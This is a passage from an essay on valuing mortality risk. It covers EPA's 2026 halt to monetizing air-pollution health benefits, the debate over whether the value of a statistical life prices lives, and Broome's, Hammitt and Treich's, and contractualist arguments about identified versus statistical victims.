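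Verguet and colleagues hope that values in this form will persuade finance ministers, who are used to thinking in shares of national income. But a minister who reads that heart disease is worth 7% of income in China may mistake the figure for a spending target. It leaves out the cost of prevention and treatment, as Verguet and colleagues acknowledge, and it refers to a gap that no known programme would close. A minister needs the value of the part of the gap that a particular programme would close, which is the kind of comparison regulators make.

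### When the two worlds barely differ

In 2024 EPA tightened its annual limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The agency announced that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion. These estimates compare the United States in 2032 under the old and new limits. Preventing 4,500 deaths among about 350 million people lowers the average risk of death by 1 in 78,000. The average reduction in risk in the comparison with the frontier is nearly 400 times as large. For a change as small as EPA's, the choice between a constant and a falling price makes almost no difference, and most of the problems with the global totals disappear, although the number of deaths and the VSL are still uncertain.

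EPA has stopped making such calculations for the two pollutants that mattered most, fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone. It wrote in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on new gas turbines, that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the release of the analysis to 12 January. EPA will still estimate how many tons of pollution a rule adds or removes, but it will not put a money value on the effects until it is confident enough in its modelling.

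The document describes how the pollutants harm people and links long-term exposure to fine particles with premature death, but it does not estimate how many deaths the rule would cause or prevent. So EPA has dropped both the count of deaths and the dollar value placed on them.

EPA gives three main reasons:

- Its earlier analyses gave the public "a false sense of precision", partly because they reported single figures instead of only ranges.
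- It often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather, the chemistry of the air and how many people live nearby.
- The effects of pollution become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner, especially where it already meets the national standards.

All three concern how reliably EPA can estimate the effects of cleaner air. The agency lists mortality valuation among its uncertainties but does not argue against the VSL.

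Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply to the agency point by point in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Hubbell once led the EPA group that estimated these benefits, so he is partly defending his own work, but much of the reply is persuasive. EPA's software has long produced ranges as well as single figures, and several scientific panels have reviewed the methods. The national standards reflect a policy decision about how much risk is acceptable, and the evidence does not show that harm stops below them. EPA still reports costs in dollars, although they are uncertain too.

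Their most important objection is that deaths without a money value cannot be compared with costs, and they expect this to produce rules that are too weak. Leaving a benefit out of a sum of costs and benefits has the same effect as setting it to zero. Someone who is unsure whether a rule will prevent 1,000 deaths or 5,000 has no reason to enter zero.

EPA's criticism of the benefit-per-ton method is the strongest part of its case, and Hubbell and Krupnick do not answer it directly. A national average can be badly wrong for a plant in an empty desert or one beside a large city. That is a good reason to model where the pollution goes or to report a wider range, but not to omit the estimate.

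EPA says that not putting a money value on health effects is different from not considering them, according to ABC News' *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (2026). Feldscher (2026) overstates the change in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, writing that the agency will consider only the costs to industry, when the turbine analysis does discuss health. But EPA has not said how officials should weigh a dollar figure for costs against a written discussion of health effects such as asthma.

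The turbine rule itself is a minor case. EPA expects about 44 new turbines a year, three of which will face higher costs. The rule tightens limits on nitrogen oxides for some turbines and loosens them for certain large, efficient ones. These gases help form ozone and fine particles. EPA's yearly estimates for 2027 to 2032 add up to a change in emissions between a 765-ton decrease and a 220-ton increase, so it is unclear whether the rule will improve or harm health.

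EPA does estimate a net saving of between $33.8 million and $87.0 million at a 3% discount rate. At the $14.1 million VSL that the Department of Health and Human Services uses, between two and six additional expected deaths would offset this saving. The estimate is also less reliable than it looks because it includes 30 years of lower fuel bills for the efficient turbines but counts the operating costs of stricter controls only until 2032.

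The rule took effect on 16 March 2026, according to EPA's later correction, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). The Environmental Defense Fund has published a filing that calls the failure to quantify and consider health benefits unlawful and arbitrary. EPA has promised to seek peer review of any new methods but has set no date for returning to money values.

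Critics worry more about larger rules. Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* warns that EPA seems likely to overlook health effects in other rollbacks, including its plans for the fine-particle standard. In February 2026 the agency repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and in September it rolled back those for power plants. Both changes will also increase ordinary air pollution.

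Researchers outside the agency have begun to publish the missing figures. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) estimates that these rollbacks, together with a proposed weakening of other vehicle standards, will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. It also estimates that the health benefits lost from the power plant rollback alone are more than double the savings EPA expects from it.

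## Whether a price on risk is a price on life

The money value given for 40 million avoidable deaths comes from how people trade money for small changes in risk, though a reader may picture 40 million people rescued. Critics therefore object that economists have confused many small reductions in risk with lives saved.

People who make this complaint can mean different things. Some mean that nobody knows whether a programme will prevent any deaths. Others mean that nobody facing certain death would treat the VSL as the price of survival, or that a sum of money does not measure how much good a longer life does.

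### An expected death is not a known rescue

Suppose the programme for 10,000 people removes a hazard that gives each of them, independently, a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. The chance that the hazard would have killed nobody is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

The programme therefore has a 37% chance of saving no one, a 37% chance of saving exactly one person, an 18% chance of saving two and an 8% chance of saving more. On average, it saves one. The group pays the same amount in every case and never learns how many people were saved. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) acknowledges that the agency's policies make an early death less likely for each individual but do not assure anyone of escaping it.

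It would be wrong to tell this group that their money will save a life. That uncertainty hardly matters for a whole country. EPA expected its 2024 limit on fine particles to prevent up to 4,500 deaths in 2032. If the average is 4,500 and people's risks are independent, there is a 95% chance that the actual number is between about 4,370 and 4,630. For 40 million expected deaths, the margin is about 0.03% either way, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about relative risks and counterfactuals.

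A single value of a statistical life (VSL) treats independent and shared risks alike. If 10,000 people each face an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, a programme that removes the risk averts one expected death. So does making a reactor safe if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident this year that would kill everyone in a town of 10,000. But the reactor programme will almost certainly save nobody, and it has a tiny chance of saving the whole town. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths has a reason to reject valuing the two programmes equally, but that reason concerns how bad it is for many people to die at once, not whether safety programmes save lives.

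### What people would pay to escape certain death

A VSL of $10 million is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not what one person would pay to avoid certain death. Someone about to die who has no use for money after death would pay everything they could raise to live, which might be $60,000. The same person might refuse any sum offered in exchange for dying.

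Economists and officials have been saying something like this for decades. Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, collects several of their disclaimers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote in 1995 that analysts value a change in the risk of death, "not human life itself". The economist Kip Viscusi wrote in 2008 that "value of life" is in many respects a misnomer for the value of small risks to life. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget warned that the phrase wrongly suggests an attempt to value individual lives, and EPA repeated the warning. (The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) later ordered the budget office to revoke the guidance containing this sentence and reinstate the version of 2003.)

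In *Reference Case Guidelines for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Global Health and Development*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2019) define the value of a statistical life (VSL) as the rate at which a person would trade money they could spend on other things for a small change in their own risk of death. They say it is not the value that the person, society or the government places on "averting a death with certainty".

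These statements correctly describe what researchers measure. But an economist who prints one of them and then applies the VSL to a risk reduction of 18 in 1,000 has ignored it. The objection that nobody would pay the VSL to escape certain death is therefore a serious problem for totals that apply the rate for small risks to large ones. It is much less of a problem for the totals of Chang and Verguet and their colleagues, because they lower the price as the risk reduction grows.

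### New names for the same number

Dockins, Maguire and colleagues (2018), in *What's in a Name?*, trace the confusion to how analysts report their results. Analysts add up small risk reductions, report the total as "lives saved" per year, and scale up people's payments to match. The reader then sees a number of lives and a price for each, but not the small risks behind them.

The results have embarrassed EPA. Journalists called its lower value for older people the "senior death discount", and after members of the American Association of Retired Persons protested, Congress barred the agency from adjusting the value for age. In 2008 an Associated Press story headlined "An American Life Worth Less Today" reported that EPA had lowered its value of a statistical life (VSL). Hundreds of outlets carried the story, and the comedian Stephen Colbert did a segment on it.

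Several people have tried to solve the problem with a smaller unit. The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Pega and colleagues also mention a "standardized mortality unit" of 1 in 10,000. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a micromort is worth $10 and avoiding a standardized mortality unit is worth $1,000.

EPA proposed replacing "value of a statistical life" with "value of mortality risk", reported in dollars per one-in-a-million risk, because the older term makes the agency sound as if it is forcing people to choose between their money and their lives. In its 2011 review, the EPA Science Advisory Board was enthusiastic about a change but preferred "value of risk reduction", since people value having less risk, not the risk itself. It advised the agency to test the wording on the public before adopting it.

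The economist Trudy Ann Cameron went furthest, proposing a replacement for the term VSL in *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* (2010). Cameron considers the label very reasonable among economists but especially unhelpful everywhere else, and suggests "willingness to swap" other goods and services for a "microrisk" reduction in the chance of sudden death, with similar phrases for other risks. "Swap" makes it plain that people give up other things they want. Cameron also objects to the search for a single VSL, because what people will give up may depend on the size of the risk change, the kind of risk and who they are. This objection is more substantive than the objection to the label, because meeting it would change the totals.

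Dockins and colleagues eventually tested the wording in three discussion groups with members of the public near Washington and four with EPA staff who were not economists. Several participants who read a newspaper article about rail safety thought its $9.1 million figure was the worth of one individual life. One suspected that "statistical" was meant to make an emotional subject sound abstract. Others understood that the article was about lowering a risk. "Value of reduced mortality risk" did best of the 17 candidate terms, although participants in an early group had wanted to drop the word "value" as well as "life". The groups were small, and the members of the public were older and richer than Americans in general, so the results are weak evidence that the new term would prevent another controversy like the one in 2008.

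Renaming the value of a statistical life (VSL) doesn't change the total. Forty million expected deaths equal 40 trillion micromorts, or one-in-a-million risks of death. At the global average VSL of 3.76 million international dollars, each micromort is worth 3.76 dollars, so the total is still about 150 trillion dollars. EPA says its own proposal to rename the VSL would also use the same data and give the same aggregate benefits.

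A small unit can still help an analyst notice a mistake. Moving a resident of the polluted city in their early seventies to the frontier removes 18,000 micromorts a year, which comes to $180,000 at $10 each. An analyst who sees that figure is more likely to ask whether a person with $62,500 a year would pay it than one who sees only "18 deaths averted per 1,000 people."

### Broome's reply to the disclaimers

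Broome's more basic objection to the disclaimers is that a risk is bad only because of what it is a risk of, so "to value a risk to life is indeed to value a life". When a new railway will save passengers time, planners don't know in advance which passengers will benefit, yet they don't usually speak of "the value of a statistical hour".

Broome supports this with a short proof. Imagine n people who are alike in every respect that affects the value of their lives. A threat will kill one of them at random unless society pays a cost c to avert it. Let u be the utility of an outcome from society's point of view. The entries in brackets show whether each person is alive (a) or dead (d), and the last entry is the cost.

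1. If society averts the threat, everyone lives and utility is u(a, a, …, a, c).
2. If it does not, each person has a 1 in n chance of being the one who dies. Expected utility is then an average of n terms, one for each possible victim. The first term is u(d, a, …, a, 0), the second has the d in second place, and so on.
3. Because the people are alike, all n terms are equal, so the average is the same as the first term, u(d, a, …, a, 0).
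4. The gain from averting the threat is therefore u(a, a, …, a, c) − u(d, a, …, a, 0).
5. Now suppose that the threat will certainly kill the first person. With the cost paid, utility is u(a, a, …, a, c), and without it u(d, a, …, a, 0). The gain is exactly the same as in step 4.

Society should spend at most the cost C at which the gain falls to zero, and C is the same for the random person as for the named one. If the people are not alike, the amount for a random person is roughly the average of the individual amounts, and exactly the average if utility falls in proportion to cost.

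People's own payments seem to conflict with this, since they behave so differently for small risks and for certain death. In *How to value a person's life*, Broome attributes the difference to the dead-anyway effect, in which a dollar does less good to someone who may not live to spend it. Each dollar of compensation therefore does less good as the risk grows, so compensation is not a consistent measure of risk.

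The table uses the one-year model from earlier, in which the VSL is 160 times annual income, to show how much the measure can vary. Each row describes a hazard that causes one expected death, and the last two columns are in multiples of annual income.

| Who bears the risk | Total loss of expected utility | Most they would pay to remove it | Compensation they would need to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
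| 10,000 people, 1 in 10,000 each | One life's worth | 159 | 161 |
| 100 people, 1 in 100 each | One life's worth | 80 | 399 |

The loss of utility is the same in both rows, but concentrating the risk halves the payment and more than doubles the compensation. Limited income contributes to the difference as well as the chance of dying, so Broome's explanation covers only part of it. The conclusion still holds, because neither amount tracks the loss.

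Broome also thinks economists began valuing statistical lives because the compensation required for a certain death was enormous, and would have ruled out every big engineering project that kills a worker. In his view, they should have concluded that compensation is a bad measure. Schelling had the more respectable motive of letting the people at risk decide what safety is worth.

### What the proof assumes

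Exactly one person dies in Broome's example, whereas the number of deaths varies when 10,000 people face independent risks. To extend his result to that case, Broome has to assume that the badness of deaths is proportional to their number, which he explicitly accepts in the lecture. If badness rose with the square of the number instead, the independent risks would be twice as bad as one certain death, and the reactor 10,000 times as bad. Economists who publish totals can hardly object to Broome's assumption, since most of those totals simply add up deaths.

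The outcomes in the proof also include only who is alive and what society spent. A person who knows they are about to die may be terrified, and so may a whole town beside a reactor. Broome could add fear to each outcome, but then the random death and the named death would no longer be equally bad in every case. This is more a limit of the example than a flaw in the reasoning, since fear is itself one of the bad things that can happen.

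The proof relies mostly on expected utility theory, in steps 2 and 3. The theory implies that a lottery among equally good outcomes is exactly as good as any one of them. The proof needs utility only to rank outcomes and lotteries correctly, not to measure amounts of good. Broome's further claim, that a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is one ten-thousandth as bad as death, requires a scale on which one harm can be a definite fraction of another, so someone could accept the proof and still doubt that claim.

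### Diamond's fairness objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked expected utility theory on this point. In Broome's adaptation of his example, both threats arise at once, one to a named person and the other to somebody chosen at random, and society can afford to avert only one. The theory implies that it should not matter which. Many people feel that society should save the named person, because it is fairer for everyone to share a risk of death than for one person to bear all of it.

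Broome agrees about the fairness but keeps expected utility theory by treating fairness and goodness as separate considerations. Goodness, in this narrower sense, calls for making people's wellbeing as great as possible, while fairness calls for equalising the wellbeing of equally deserving people, or at least their chances of it. The theory describes only goodness, but a government has to consider fairness too.

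Another example shows why Broome wants to keep them apart. Two people will die without help, and there are resources to save only one. If saved, the first would live in good health, but the second would live in poor health because of an unrelated disease that has just struck. Saving the first does more good. But the disease is already a misfortune for the second person, and it seems unfair to make it a reason for letting them die. Broome thinks a lottery with equal odds would be fairest, and that fairness may sometimes outweigh doing more good. If so, society should hold the lottery while admitting that it may do less good.

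Separating fairness from good protects Broome's proof but limits its conclusion. The proof shows that, fairness aside, saving the random person does as much good as saving the named one. It does not show that a government should be indifferent between them, and Broome offers no rule for how much good to give up for fairness.

Using the compensation people would demand for a risk does not account for fairness either. In 1982 Britain's National Radiological Protection Board used this method to assess leaks from nuclear plants. For a given number of deaths, it strongly preferred a risk spread across the population to one concentrated on the plant's neighbours. Fairness might favour the same choice, but Broome calls the board's reason specious, because the compensation rises for reasons unrelated to fairness. The table above supports him, since a concern for fairness would rank the two risks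 the same way under either measure. The concentrated risk is worse by compensation (399 incomes against 161) but less bad by willingness to pay (80 against 159).

### From the value of a life to a sum of payments

In Broome's proof, C is what society ought to spend, given a social utility function that the proof assumes. The proof doesn't use anyone's willingness to pay, whereas the VSL is a rate at which individuals actually trade money for risk. Even someone who accepts every step of the proof still needs a reason to think that C equals the VSL.

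They are equal in one special case. Suppose that the 10,000 people have the same wealth w, share the cost equally, and judge outcomes by adding up everyone's utility. As before, u(w) is a living person's utility and v(w) is that of someone who has died. Saving one of them is worth the cost c as long as the utility that all of them lose by paying is no greater than the utility that one of them would lose by dying. At the limit,

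10,000·[u(w) − u(w − c/10,000)] = u(w) − v(w)

Each person's share is small, so the left side is very nearly c·u′(w), and

c ≈ [u(w) − v(w)] / u′(w)

This is the formula for the VSL of a person who will almost certainly survive the year. If the VSL is $10 million, each of the group's 10,000 members should be willing to give $1,000 to save one of them, whether or not they know the person's name, even though that person alone might be able to pay only $60,000. In this group, a price on risk is a price on life, and the disclaimers understate what the VSL measures.

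Real populations differ from this group. The VSL is the value of staying alive divided by the value of a dollar, so it can be high because the first is high or the second is low. In Hammitt's example, a person with an even chance of surviving the year would pay about twice as much for the same small risk reduction as someone who is almost sure to survive. The reduction does both people the same amount of good, since it makes the same loss less likely by the same amount. Adding the two payments therefore counts it about twice as heavily for the person in greater danger.

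Broome applies the same reasoning to age. Some surveys find that older people will pay about as much as younger ones to lower their risk of dying, and some economists take this as a reason not to value deaths by the years of life lost. Broome replies that older people plainly pay so much because money is worth less to them, since they have less time to spend it and often have more of it. "Plainly" is too strong, because many older people may also treasure the years they have left, and a survey of payments cannot separate a strong wish to live from a weak need for money. But because of that uncertainty, equal payments don't show that older and younger people benefit equally from the lower risk.

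The objection that a money amount is not an amount of good therefore stands, and philosophers are not alone in recognizing the problem. Robinson, in *Ethics and Benefit–Cost Analysis*, acknowledges that the conventional method is "based on strong normative assumptions" and relies on willingness to pay to measure individual wellbeing. Broome would still use the payments, because what one person would pay for different things is good evidence of their relative value to that person. If someone would pay $1,000 for a safer year and $500 for a holiday, the safer year is probably worth more to them. Comparing one person's $1,000 with another's requires knowing how much good a dollar does each of them, so Broome wants to multiply payments by distributional weights before adding them.

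## What changes when the victims can be known

Broome came to think that weights could make people's payments useful, but in *Trying to value a life* (1978) he argued that the attempt to value life in money was more or less doomed. A project that will kill one unknown person can pass the compensation test, yet it fails by an infinite margin once people learn who will die.

Broome assumes that the gainers actually compensate the losers. The test then reduces to the Pareto criterion, under which a change passes if someone ends up better off and no one worse off. He also assumes that the victim dies at once and leaves money to no one. No sum can compensate such a person, so the loss is infinite when measured in money. Any project that kills someone therefore fails the test, except perhaps one that also saves lives, even if it does far more good than harm. Broome thinks this difficulty led economists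 to value statistical lives.

### Mishan's device and the sealed box

Ezra Mishan had noticed the difficulty in a 1969 textbook. His workaround relies on the fact that governments rarely know whom a project will kill. The project adds a small risk to many lives, and most people will accept a finite sum to bear it. Mishan counts the total of these sums as the cost. Suppose a tunnel will kill one of 10,000 people, nobody knows which, and each would accept $1,000 for the risk. The cost is $10 million, so the tunnel passes if it is worth $12 million.

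Broome calls the device illegitimate. His cases vary who knows what, and when:

- A computer has put the names of those who will die in a sealed box. If officials open it, the people named will refuse any sum and the project fails. If they leave it shut, the project passes.
- The names will arrive tomorrow. Officials who decide today can approve a project that they know they would have to reject in the morning.
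- The government has the names but has not told the people concerned, so it can still compensate them cheaply.
- One project will kill a single known person, and another will kill a thousand unknown people. Mishan's method favours the project that kills a thousand.
- People may treat a chance of one in ten million as no chance at all and ask nothing for bearing it. A country of 50 million could then kill five of them at random and record no cost.

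Broome imagines a plan to close the only centre that treats a rare and otherwise fatal disease, while a government laboratory is still working out who has it. A thousand deaths spread over 50 million people amount to a risk of 1 in 50,000 each. At a VSL of $10 million, each person would accept $200 to bear that risk, for a large but finite total of $10 billion.

Mishan defended his method on the grounds that each person knows his own interest best. If someone would accept a given sum for a risk, that sum is the cost, even if the person has misjudged the odds. Broome replies that accurate odds would not help, because "to know a probability is only a certain sort of ignorance". The person who is going to die has an interest in refusing every offer, but doesn't know it. The government doesn't know who that person is either, but it knows there is somebody for whom no sum would be enough. It therefore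 has better information about the cost than it could get by asking people what they would accept.

He concludes that a project should be valued ex post, by what happens to people, and that valuing it ex ante, by their prospects beforehand, is useful only where the two valuations roughly agree, which they don't for deaths.

Failing the compensation test doesn't show that life is infinitely valuable. Broome imagines running the test with roses instead of money. If no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, nobody would conclude that a fine day has infinite value. Money can measure more than roses can, but as a measure it too is "not long enough to encompass life and death". Failing the test shows only that somebody will lose, so a deadly project may still be good on balance. The test can justify projects that harm nobody, but it can't settle whether a project that kills people is good.

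Some of these cases are stronger than others. The government that hides the victims' names is plainly acting badly, but that may be because it hides them. The five deaths count as free only if people ignore tiny risks. In the standard model, a one-in-ten-million risk is worth $1 at a VSL of $10 million, so the five deaths would cost $50 million, the same as any other five deaths. This case is a stronger objection to careless survey answers than to Mishan's argument.

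The sealed box is harder to dismiss, but the ex post standard rules out many choices that nobody objects to. A household that buys fire insurance and has no fire is worse off by the premium, and would not have bought the policy if it had known. The agreement is possible because nobody knows who will have the fire, and people don't usually think insurers are exploiting that ignorance. The analogy is imperfect, because the losers from insurance lose a premium and the loser from the tunnel loses their life, but it shows that a choice made in ignorance can be a good one.

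### Replies from the economists

The *Journal of Public Economics*, which had published Broome's paper, printed three critical replies in 1979: Jones-Lee's *Trying to value a life: Why Broome does not sweep clean*, a two-page note by Williams, and Buchanan and Faith's *Trying again to value a life*. Jones-Lee and Broome kept up the argument for about a decade.

In *The Economics of Safety and Physical Risk* (1989), Jones-Lee concluded that public projects change each person's risk so little that the conflict between ex ante valuation and consistency is barely noticeable in practice. He granted that a government that respects people's own attitudes to risk will sometimes make inconsistent decisions, but he thought respecting those attitudes mattered more and called it a requirement of democracy.

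Jones-Lee added that the attitudes should be those people would have after careful thought and with adequate information. If adequate information includes the contents of the sealed box, Broome wins the argument. Jones-Lee therefore has to mean information about the odds, and he must then explain why people should know their odds but need not know their fate. One reason is that officials themselves usually know only the odds. That is a good reason when nobody has the names, but it doesn't apply when the government has them.

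Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, takes a position between the two. She agrees with Broome that the dead-anyway effect makes money a misleading measure when the risk is large, but she defends ex ante valuation for small risks, even on utilitarian grounds. This fits the one-year model, in which payment and compensation are nearly equal for small risks and differ widely for large ones. Her position does not answer Broome's objection for large risks, or for anyone who thinks the tunnel's one victim has a complaint no matter how many people shared the risk.

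### Two people and one risk

Hammitt and Treich reproduce the paradox with two people and a modest risk, so it does not require a certain death or an infinite sum. In their example, a person's expected utility is the chance of survival multiplied by wealth. Money is therefore worthless after death, and an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor survivors.

Suppose that both people have wealth of 100 and are certain to survive. A project will pay each of them 12 and add an average of 0.1 to their risk of death. If they share the risk equally, or have no idea which of them will bear it, the compensation C that each requires solves

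(1 − 0.1)·(100 + C) = 100

which gives 11.1. If they know that one of them will bear a risk of 0.2 and the other none, the person in danger requires a C that solves

(1 − 0.2)·(100 + C) = 100

which gives 25. The other person requires nothing.

| | Risk shared or unknown | One person known to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk | 0.1 each | 0.2 and 0 |
| Compensation required | 11.1 each | 25 and 0 |
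| Average compensation | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| Payment from the project | 12 each | 12 each |
| Mean expected utility with the project | 100.8 | 100.8 |

The project passes in only one column, although mean expected utility rises from 100 to 100.8 in both. The safe person could not make it pass in the other by paying the person in danger. Even with all of the safe person's 12, the person in danger would have 124 and a 0.8 chance of living to spend it, for an expected utility of 99.2, which is less than 100.

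The discrepancy arises because compensation rises faster than risk, while expected utility falls in proportion to it. If the analyst multiplies each sum by what a dollar is worth to the person receiving it (0.8 for the person in danger, 1 for the safe person and 0.9 for each when neither knows), the average welfare loss is 10 in both columns.

On this evidence, the mistake is adding up amounts of money without weighting them. Broome reached nearly the same view in 1978. He accepted that a utilitarian could in theory get a finite value for a death by weighting the equivalent variation, but he saw no real possibility of doing so and did not endorse utilitarianism anyway.

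Mean expected utility also has an awkward implication, which Hammitt and Treich mention in a note. In this model, money does the most good when it goes to the person most likely to be alive to spend it. If the endangered person gives up the 12, that person's expected utility is 80 and the other's is 124, so the mean rises to 102. A government that maximised the mean would take money from the person it had put in danger, rather than compensate them, and give it to the other.

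### The choice of variation reverses the result

The example uses one of the four measures set out at the start, the compensation people require to accept a project that raises risk. Hammitt and Treich analyze all four, and their proofs cover any utility function that meets the standard assumptions. The example uses specific numbers to make the pattern easier to see.

In the table, utility is the square root of wealth for the living and zero for the dead. Both people again have wealth of 100. The project that raises risk lowers the chance of survival from 1 to an average of 0.9, and the project that lowers risk raises it from 0.8 to an average of 0.9. The figures are averages per person.

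| Project | Measure | Risk change shared or unknown | One person known to get all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises risk | Compensating: WTA to put up with it | 23.5 | 28.1 |
| Lowers risk | Compensating: WTP to have it | 21.0 | 18.0 |
| Raises risk | Equivalent: WTP to prevent it | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Lowers risk | Equivalent: WTA to go without it | 26.6 | 28.1 |

With compensating variations, knowing whose risk will change makes either project look worse, because the harmful one seems to cost more and the helpful one seems to bring less. With equivalent variations, the same knowledge makes both look better. (If an extra dollar were worth the same at every level of wealth, it would leave the equivalent variations unchanged.)

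The pattern is different again for safety, where information raises the amounts people would accept (WTA) and lowers the amounts they would pay (WTP). When the people affected are known, an analyst will therefore tend to recommend more protection using WTA and less using WTP. So Broome's paradox describes only one row of the table, and cost-benefit analysis favours known victims in only half the cases.

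Hammitt and Treich also point out that this allows strategic behavior. Someone who knows which people a project will affect can publish or withhold that information, or speed up or delay the decision, to favor the result they want.

### The trapped miner

Both people in the table start with the same risk. A trapped miner, however, is in far more danger than anybody else and has far more to gain from a rescue.

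Hammitt and Treich consider a project that would save 20 of 50 people who will otherwise die, and vary how many people are at risk. With the same square-root utility, the total that those at risk would pay, in multiples of one person's wealth, is 40.8 if 1,000 people are at risk, 49.0 if 100 are, and 53.3 if 60 are. The total rises as the risk is concentrated on fewer people, but it falls back to 50 if only 50 are at risk and all of them will die without the project. Each would then pay all their wealth, and there are fewer of them. The dead-anyway effect raises the total, while the limit set by people's wealth lowers it. If extra dollars had the same value at every level of wealth, the total would keep rising.

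Linnerooth argues that willingness to pay gives priority to people at high risk and so saves fewer lives overall. This is true of the smaller steps in this example but not of the last one. Hammitt and Treich find that benefit-cost analysis does not systematically favour identified victims over statistical ones. They treat the difference as a matter of degree. Victims are statistical when everyone faces the same risk, given the available information, and become more identified as those risks diverge.

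Sympathy, at least in its simplest form, does not supply the missing reason either. A pure altruist cares about another person's wellbeing as that person sees it, and so is glad that they are safer and sorry that they have to pay for it. Whether the altruist approves of a project therefore depends on whether it is worth its cost to the people it protects. Adding such concerns cannot turn a bad project into a good one, whether or not anyone knows the victims' names.

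Hammitt and Treich suggest political reasons why people seem to care so much more about the miner than about next year's road deaths. A mining company's director who refuses to pay for a rescue may face a lawsuit, even after spending heavily on preventing accidents. Small groups with a lot at stake lobby harder than large groups with a little at stake each. Officials sympathize with people they can picture, and politicians gain from acting on voters' similar sympathy.

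Linnerooth doubts that names matter as much as people suppose. A ship lost at sea moves the public whether or not anyone has a passenger list. People may be responding to the fact that somebody is in serious peril. If so, they object to concentrated danger, even when they don't know who faces it.

She also questions whether governments really spend more on identified lives. She cites estimates of $10,000 per life year for kidney transplants and $50,000 for home dialysis, against US government values of $300,000 to $1 million per statistical life. The units differ, but for a person with 40 years left, the government values come to between $7,500 and $25,000 per undiscounted life year. Transplants fall within that range, while dialysis costs twice the top of it. The comparison is too rough to show whether governments favor identified lives.

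Counting expected deaths or life years without pricing them would remove the effect of knowing who the victims are, since expected numbers don't depend on whose risk changes, but people would still want to rescue those in danger. When Oregon ranked medical treatments partly in this way, dental caps for exposed pulp ranked above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill. Critics objected that the method didn't give priority to people whose lives were in danger.

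### Prospects and outcomes

For a utilitarian, welfare is the same whether judged ex ante or ex post, because the average of people's expected utilities equals the expected average of their utilities (100.8 in the two-person example). The two judgements can differ for anyone who also cares how benefits and harms are distributed, because people with equal prospects can end up with very unequal outcomes.

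In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both follow expected utility theory, and society respects everyone's preferences over prospects, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. This makes the conflict hard to avoid, because anyone who rejects the sum must also reject one of the assumptions. Diamond, who raised the fairness objection, rejected expected utility theory for society. Others reject ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects.

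According to Hammitt and Treich, Ulph suggested in a 1982 article, *The role of ex ante and ex post decisions in the valuation of life*, that Broome's paradox comes from an inappropriate social welfare function, meaning a utilitarian one. Hammitt and Treich's own example makes that hard to accept as a full explanation, since utilitarian welfare is the only quantity that stays the same while the compensation total changes.

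Ulph's suggestion raises the question of whether welfare should stay the same when the victims' names become known. With the names known, the two people's prospects are 89.6 and 112, compared with 100 each before the project. A rule that considered only the person with the worse prospects would reject the project. With the names unknown, both have prospects of 100.8, and the same rule would accept it. So an ex ante egalitarian would also change their judgment of the project when the names are revealed.

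An ex post egalitarian does not. Whether or not anyone knows who bears the risk of 0.2, there is one chance in five that somebody dies, and an evaluator who looks only at final outcomes gives both cases the same verdict. (If the two people instead faced separate risks of 0.1, there would also be a 1% chance that both died, so for this evaluator a shared risk is not quite the same thing as an unknown one.)

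Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against ex ante Pareto. They consider choices between an option that has somewhat higher expected value for each person and one that leaves those who end up worst off substantially better off. Their real example is the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision about mammograms. The tunnel illustrates the advice in their title. Everyone gains $1,200 and bears a risk that they would accept for $1,000, so all 10,000 people prefer the tunnel. With full information, a decision-maker would know that one person would die so that 9,999 others could each be $1,200 better off. Someone who gives enough extra weight to the worst off would refuse, whoever the victim was. If the victim's identity makes no difference to the answer, there seems to be no reason to wait to learn it, and the decision-maker should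 refuse now, against everyone's wishes.

This is a better version of the sealed-box argument because it doesn't depend on the compensation test. On this view, the agreement of the 10,000 carries little weight because it lasts only while they all lack a fact that will turn one of them against the tunnel. But a utilitarian with full information would still build the tunnel, so the advice makes a difference only to people who already give priority to the worst off. It also settles a choice only when full information would always lead to the same answer. It doesn't settle the two-person example, where there is an 80% chance that nobody dies, and a decision-maker who knew that nobody would die would go ahead.

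Contractualism, the moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, takes the opposite side. It tests a principle by the objections that individuals could reasonably make on their own behalf, and doesn't let small objections add up to outweigh a large one. Scanlon originally judged these objections by outcomes, an approach called ex post contractualism. Suppose a vaccine will spare 10,000 children a painful illness and kill one of them. The child who dies has a far stronger complaint than any child who would have been ill for two weeks, so an ex post contractualist has to forbid the vaccine. That seems wrong, since parents would choose the vaccine for each child separately.

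Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging by each person's prospects instead. Every child's prospects are better with the vaccine, so nobody has a complaint when it is given. Judging by prospects also lets the numbers count without aggregating. If one programme would save 100 of 10,000 people at random and another would save 200, the larger one offers every person twice the chance of rescue, so each can prefer it on their own behalf.

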